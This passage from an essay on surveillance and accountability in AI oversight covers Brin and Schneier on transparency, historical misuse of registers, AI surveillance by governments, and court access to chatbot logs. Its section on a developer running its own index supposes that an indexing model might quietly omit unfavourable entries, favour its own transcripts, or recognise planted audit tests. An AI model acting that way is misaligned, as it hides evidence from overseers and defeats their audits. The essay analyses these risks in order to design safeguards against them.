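Bostrom's argument applies to AI oversight most strongly in the case of someone who secretly runs a dangerous model on a private computer. The tag would film the screen, so encryption would not hide the activity. But the tag records people, and in the Hugging Face case no person had planned the attack. Bostrom also admits that surveillance within a country may do little when powerful states have reasons to act destructively. If a government were racing a rival to build dangerous AI, its own surveillance system would not stop it.

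### Brin and the right to watch the watchers

In *The Challenge of an Open Society*, Brin describes two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, anyone can watch any camera, including those in police headquarters and the room where officers monitor the streets. Street crime has nearly vanished from both, but only officers in the second city know that the public may be watching when they arrest a shoplifter.

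Brin thinks the cameras are coming whatever the law says, so the only choice is who gets to use them. His evidence that they cut crime includes the English town of King's Lynn, where he says crime in and near the watched areas fell to a seventieth of its earlier level. That drop was not typical. In 2019 Eric Piza and colleagues combined 40 years of studies and found about 13% less crime in places with cameras than in comparable places without them. Brin's main argument doesn't depend on how much cameras cut crime, because it is about restraining the people in charge.

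Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, replies that information is worth more to those who already have power. A police officer who learns someone's name can search databases and put that person on a watch list, but that person gains no comparable power by learning the officer's name. Schneier suggests treating power as an exponent. If an amount of information I is worth Iᵖ to a holder with power p, doubling I from 2 to 4 raises its value from 2 to 4 for a citizen with p = 1 and from 8 to 64 for a police force with p = 3. This is a metaphor and nobody has measured p, but it explains why equal disclosure could widen a gap in power.

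Schneier favours recording officials. In 2005 a New York detective questioned Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old murder suspect, and later denied doing so under oath. Crespo had secretly recorded the questioning on an MP3 player. Prosecutors then offered Crespo seven years instead of fifteen and charged the detective with perjury.

Brin replies in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* by asking who would decide which people were powerful enough to watch. He expects the powerful to write the exceptions. Ordinary people can also pool their power through unions and campaign groups, and can set one powerful institution against another. AI oversight already works partly like this, with journalists, rival companies and groups such as METR examining the same developers.

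Brin compares an open society to a restaurant, where people rarely eavesdrop because other diners would notice. The comparison holds for an index only if people can see who has searched for them. Searching also costs money, so people with more money could search more. At $210 per person per year, $100 would pay for AI to read about six months of one person's video, while $1 billion would cover nearly five million people for a year. A commenter on *The Transparent Society*, an online essay that defends Brin's idea, also points out that the ability to process information is unequal.

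Another commenter there expects any attempt to stop halfway, leaving everyone visible except those at the top. The essay's author answers that people should then undo it entirely, but by then those at the top could use the index against anyone who tried. Brin's second city would also expose less than the full record, because homes there remain private.

### Garfinkel on searching without collecting

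Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued in a 2018 talk that technology could make surveillance both more private and more accountable. He gave the example of a bomb-sniffing dog. A police officer who opens a bag sees everything in it, whereas a perfectly accurate dog reveals only whether there is a bomb. The owner can also hear whether the dog barked, so the officer can't easily lie about the result.

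Software could examine data and show people only what matters. Overseers could measure its error rate and log its actions more easily than they could with human officers. Software is also unlikely to look up a former girlfriend, which NSA staff did often enough to call the practice "LoveInt".

Some cryptographic methods don't require anyone to collect the data in readable form. In Garfinkel's example, police search for a bank robber's phone by looking for numbers that appear in the records of three different phone masts. Researchers showed in 2014 how to find these numbers without revealing all the other numbers. OpenAI and Hugging Face could have used a similar method to compare stolen credentials.

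In a toy version, both companies use the same public rule to turn a credential into the number 6. OpenAI has a secret number, 3, and Hugging Face has another, 5. Each raises the 6 to its secret power and sends the other the remainder after division by 23:

- OpenAI sends 6³ mod 23 = 9, and Hugging Face calculates 9⁵ mod 23 = 8.
- Hugging Face sends 6⁵ mod 23 = 2, and OpenAI calculates 2³ mod 23 = 8.

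Both get 8, so they know the credentials match, although neither sent the credential itself. Real systems use enormous numbers so that nobody can work backwards.

Garfinkel also describes zero-knowledge proofs, which let an agency prove it is following an approved rule without publishing the rule's details. The rule may still be unjust. A dog can be trained to detect bombs or banned newspapers, so whoever chooses the target keeps most of the power. These methods also need a precise question, such as whether credentials match, but METR had to read widely before it knew what to ask about the Hugging Face attack.

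Automation also removes people who might refuse an order. The Stasi needed thousands of informers and officers to cooperate, while whoever controls the index might need only a few engineers and a model that follows instructions.

### What holders of large files have done

Governments have often used files for purposes that the people in them never expected. Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept thorough population registers that included people's religion. After Germany invaded in 1940, the occupiers used these registers to find Jews. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about a quarter of those in France. The two occupations differed in other ways too, so the registers don't explain the whole gap, but members of the Dutch resistance thought them important enough to set fire to Amsterdam's registry in 1943.

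Legal promises have also failed. The US Census Bureau promised confidentiality, but Congress suspended that protection in 1942. The bureau had already used the 1940 census to tell the army which neighbourhoods had Japanese American residents, whom the army then interned. In 2007, Margo Anderson and William Seltzer found that the bureau had also given the Treasury the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

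Sometimes whoever holds the records breaks the rules. The FBI bugged Martin Luther King Jr.'s hotel rooms, and in 1964 it sent him a recording with an anonymous letter that he understood as urging him to kill himself. King was a critic of the FBI, and the people most likely to challenge whoever controls the index, such as journalists and safety researchers, would be in a similar position.

Historians study these cases because they went badly, so the cases can't show how often large files lead to abuse. Denmark has had a central population register since 1968 without comparable abuse, and researchers use it routinely. But Denmark has been a stable democracy throughout, and nobody can promise the same of every future controller of a permanent record.

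### Government surveillance with AI in 2025 and 2026

In the United States, officials have been linking files that agencies collected for separate purposes. In April 2025 the tax authority agreed to share addresses with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. A federal judge ruled that November that the sharing was probably unlawful, but the tax authority had already handed over the addresses.

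404 Media reported in January 2026 that ICE was using ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir. ELITE is in effect a small index. It shows possible targets for deportation on a map and opens a file on each person, with a confidence score for their address. A wrong address could send armed officers to the wrong house. The tool's sources include data from the US health department.

ICE officers also use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people from their faces. Illinois and Chicago said in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used it more than 100,000 times. According to a government document that 404 Media obtained, the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, even those of US citizens.

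London's Metropolitan Police limit their use of facial recognition by comparing passers-by only with a list of wanted people and almost immediately deleting the facial data of anyone who doesn't match. In the year to September 2025, they scanned more than three million faces and reported 962 arrests and ten false alerts. That false-positive rate is very low, though eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Parliament has not passed a law specifically limiting the technology, so a later police chief could lengthen the list or keep the facial data.

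These systems show that governments will use AI to search for people once they can. The systems provide almost no evidence that their records help anyone oversee AI, since the agencies didn't collect them for that purpose.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The companies that supply AI can also try to limit what governments do with it. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance, which it called illegal.

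Anthropic replied that the law had not kept up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of a person's whole life. An index does essentially the same thing, and no agency would have to record anything new.

On February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Defense Department within hours of the first announcement. After criticism, OpenAI said it had added terms that forbid intentional surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses purchased data.

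Anthropic sued in two courts, which have reached different conclusions:

| Court | Decision | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Federal district court in California, August 27 | For Anthropic | The government had punished the company for criticising it |
| Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., September 25 | For the government, 2–1 | Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations |

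The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's supporting record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model. At a hearing, government lawyers had argued that AI models are so large and opaque that the department can't evaluate them as it would hardware.

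The Washington case concerned a designation under a different law. The dissenting judge wrote that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The California ruling was still in effect after the September decision. In October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to reconsider (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

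The dispute shows that a supplier's refusal is a real but weak check on an index controller. The government could turn to a rival and make refusal very expensive. It is also debatable whether a private company should decide how an elected government uses a tool. A law on bulk purchases of personal data would limit every supplier and agency at once, without relying on a company's willingness to lose contracts.

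### Court orders for stored ChatGPT conversations

Courts can also open records that people expected to disappear. In May 2025 a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. The order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI did not store their data.

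The duty to save new conversations ended that September. In November the judge ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI said more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case and offered to search for the relevant ones instead. A second judge upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names helps, but people often tell chatbots enough about their jobs, families and illnesses for someone to recognise them.

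Police can also seek information about individual users. In October 2025, Forbes reported on the first known US warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user from particular prompts, which was issued in a child-abuse investigation. In February 2026, a federal judge ruled that a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude about his own case were not protected by legal privilege.

This is surveillance with many of the safeguards that the worst historical cases lacked, including public rulings, opposing lawyers and limits on who may read the material. But millions of users had no say in what happened to their conversations, and the judge rejected some users' attempts to join the copyright case. Any company that kept the full record would constantly receive requests like these, from divorce lawyers as well as prosecutors.

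### Opting in under social pressure

Surveillance may spread without governments compelling anyone to take part. AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026) argues that AI assistants with access to people's lives will soon be able to vouch for their users' characters. People with good reports will share them with employers, landlords and possible partners, and anyone who doesn't will begin to look suspicious, a process economists call unraveling.

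Suppose ten job applicants have reliability scores of 10, 20 and so on up to 100. If nobody shares a score, an employer assumes each applicant has the average, 55. The applicants with 60 or more gain by sharing theirs, and the employer then assumes the rest have an average of 30. Those with 40 and 50 now gain by sharing too, and this continues until only the applicant with 10 stays silent.

Drawbacks to sharing can stop this. If applicants dislike being watched as much as losing 25 points, only those with 70 or more end up sharing. AI Frontiers predicts that AI will make sharing easier and the reports more credible, which would remove many of the current drawbacks. It cites the more than 21 million US drivers who already let insurers monitor their driving for discounts of up to 40%, and China's Zhima Credit, a voluntary scoring service that claims more than 700 million users.

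People may be less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In laboratory experiments, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people often withheld bad news and benefited, because others did not assume the worst. AI Frontiers also says that privacy laws can't stop people from volunteering information. But such laws can stop others from asking for it. US law already bars most employers from requesting workers' genetic information or making them take lie-detector tests.

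Unraveling could help oversight if it affected AI companies instead. If the developers with the best safety records opened their logs to auditors, customers might wonder about those that did not. An ordinary person's recordings are different because they also include friends and colleagues who never agreed to share anything.

### When the overseen company or its AI runs the index

Few organisations could index a very large record, and the leading AI developers are among them. A developer that did so would run the system people used to investigate it. OpenAI was in a similar position after the Hugging Face attack, when it chose the transcripts, questions and redactions, and supplied the model that did much of the reading.

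A METR staff member describes a milder version of the problem on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to show that each question it asked companies was relevant to that risk, and it couldn't simply ask them to describe their training in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. A friend of the staff member compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

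Whoever controls the index could hide far more than a company answering a questionnaire. Deleting an entry from a tamper-evident log leaves a trace, but omitting it from search results does not. The indexing model might also omit entries without instruction from the company. METR's AI analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, and a model that indexed its own transcripts might judge them even more leniently. A developer could also train a model to protect the company's interests, which would then bias every search.

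Auditors could test whether an index hides entries that count against its developer by planting such entries and then searching for them. As with random samples, if the index hides 5% of such entries, planting 60 would give auditors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The test fails if the indexing model can recognise planted entries, as models sometimes recognise other tests.

It would be safer if another organisation held the original entries and indexed a random sample of them with a different company's model. The two models may share some errors, but there would be no particular reason to expect the second to favour the first company. The indexing model's activity log also has to go to someone else, because otherwise the model would be summarising the evidence about itself.

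### What each remedy prevents

| Remedy | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Separate holders | One agency searching everything | Agreements or laws that pool the data |
| Approval by several parties | Secret searches by an insider | Pressure on all the approvers |
| Logged searches | Casual snooping | False reasons, and logs that nobody checks |
| Deletion dates | New uses for old records | Early misuse, and court orders to keep data |
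| Privacy-preserving analysis | Reading individual conversations | Harmful questions, and rare events |
| Open AI research | Hiding how a developer builds its models | Leaked methods, and misuse by customers |

Dividing the records between separate holders would not have protected any of the tax addresses once the two agencies had agreed to share them. Separation works best when the holders have different interests, as when a company keeps the transcripts and an outside body keeps the hashes.

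The system can be designed to require approval from several parties, for example by splitting a decryption key among five organisations so that any three can unlock a search. If each has an independent 10% chance of approving an abusive request, the chance that at least three approve it is less than 1%. But the approvers may not be independent, or may hear only one side. The US court that approves intelligence surveillance rejected only about a dozen of some 34,000 applications between 1979 and 2012. It also made the government change many others, so the rejections alone understate its influence.

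The evidence on whether logging searches exposes misuse is mixed. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported twelve cases of deliberate misuse in the previous decade. One employee searched for a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and an audit caught him four days later. Another listened to foreign women's calls for about five years, and the agency found out only after one of the women became suspicious. A police chief in Sedgwick, Kansas, searched a network of number-plate cameras 228 times for his former girlfriend and her new partner, entering false reasons.

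Logs can also expose lawful uses that the public might want to stop. In May 2025 a Texas officer searched more than 83,000 such cameras across the country for a woman and gave her abortion as the reason. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. The public learned of the search because journalists obtained the log.

Making searches less convenient seems to help too. The FBI used to include foreign-intelligence data in its staff's searches by default. After it made staff opt in and required a lawyer's approval for large batches, searches of that data for Americans fell from about 3 million one year to about 119,000 the next. By 2024 the official count was about 5,500, which is probably too low because the Justice Department later found that some staff had used a filter that worked like a search but did not count as one.

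Deletion is the only one of these remedies that still protects people if the controller later becomes malicious, provided the records are deleted before then. But deletion also removes evidence that incident investigators need, so the best retention period would depend on the material. A record of an agent's payments could be kept for years, and a private conversation for days.

Anthropic's Clio, which Alex Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, analyses conversations without having staff read them. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and another model describes each group. Clio discards groups with too few users and then checks the descriptions for private information. On artificial data, it recovered the original mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of spam-producing accounts whose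 conversations looked harmless individually.

Anthropic's Clio is promising for finding common problems in AI logs. But it discards small groups of conversations to protect privacy, so an agent that deletes one company's database might never appear in the results. For safety investigations, authorised Anthropic staff can trace a group back to individual accounts, so users still have to trust the company.

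### Opening AI research instead of private life

The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts about AI, has proposed "total research transparency" as part of Plan A, the agreement between the United States and China that it recommends in its AI 2040 scenario. The public could see nearly all the code, experiments and training runs at leading developers, and anyone could pay to run their own experiments. Developers would still protect customers' data and the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

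Everything leaving a research data centre would go into a public database, at no more than about one megabyte a second. At that rate, stealing a two-terabyte model would use the entire allowance for more than three weeks, and the transfer would be publicly visible. People could ask an AI inside the data centre to search its internal records, but the answer would also become public.

This applies Brin's idea to the organisations with the most power over AI, so it avoids much of Schneier's objection. It would also reduce METR's problem of having to know what to ask before seeing the evidence. Thousands of outsiders, including researchers at rival companies, could look for broken promises or for signs that a developer had given a model secret loyalties.

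The main drawback is that useful methods would spread to people who might build dangerous AI in secret. The project very roughly estimates that about 67% of advances in algorithms would leak, compared with 47% if outside auditors worked inside a closed research site and published redacted reports. It accepts the extra leakage because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than secret projects. The METR staff member likes the idea but thinks it would be very hard to achieve, because companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. A more limited system of outside audits, with embedded assessors, seems more likely.

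Open research also reveals more about how developers build AI than about what customers do with it. Under Plan A, developers would log work in dangerous fields such as research on engineered pandemics, but ordinary business use of older models could leave no record. If the hospital's prescribing agent ran on an older model, anyone could examine how its developer had trained it, but there might be no log of the renewal that harmed the patient.
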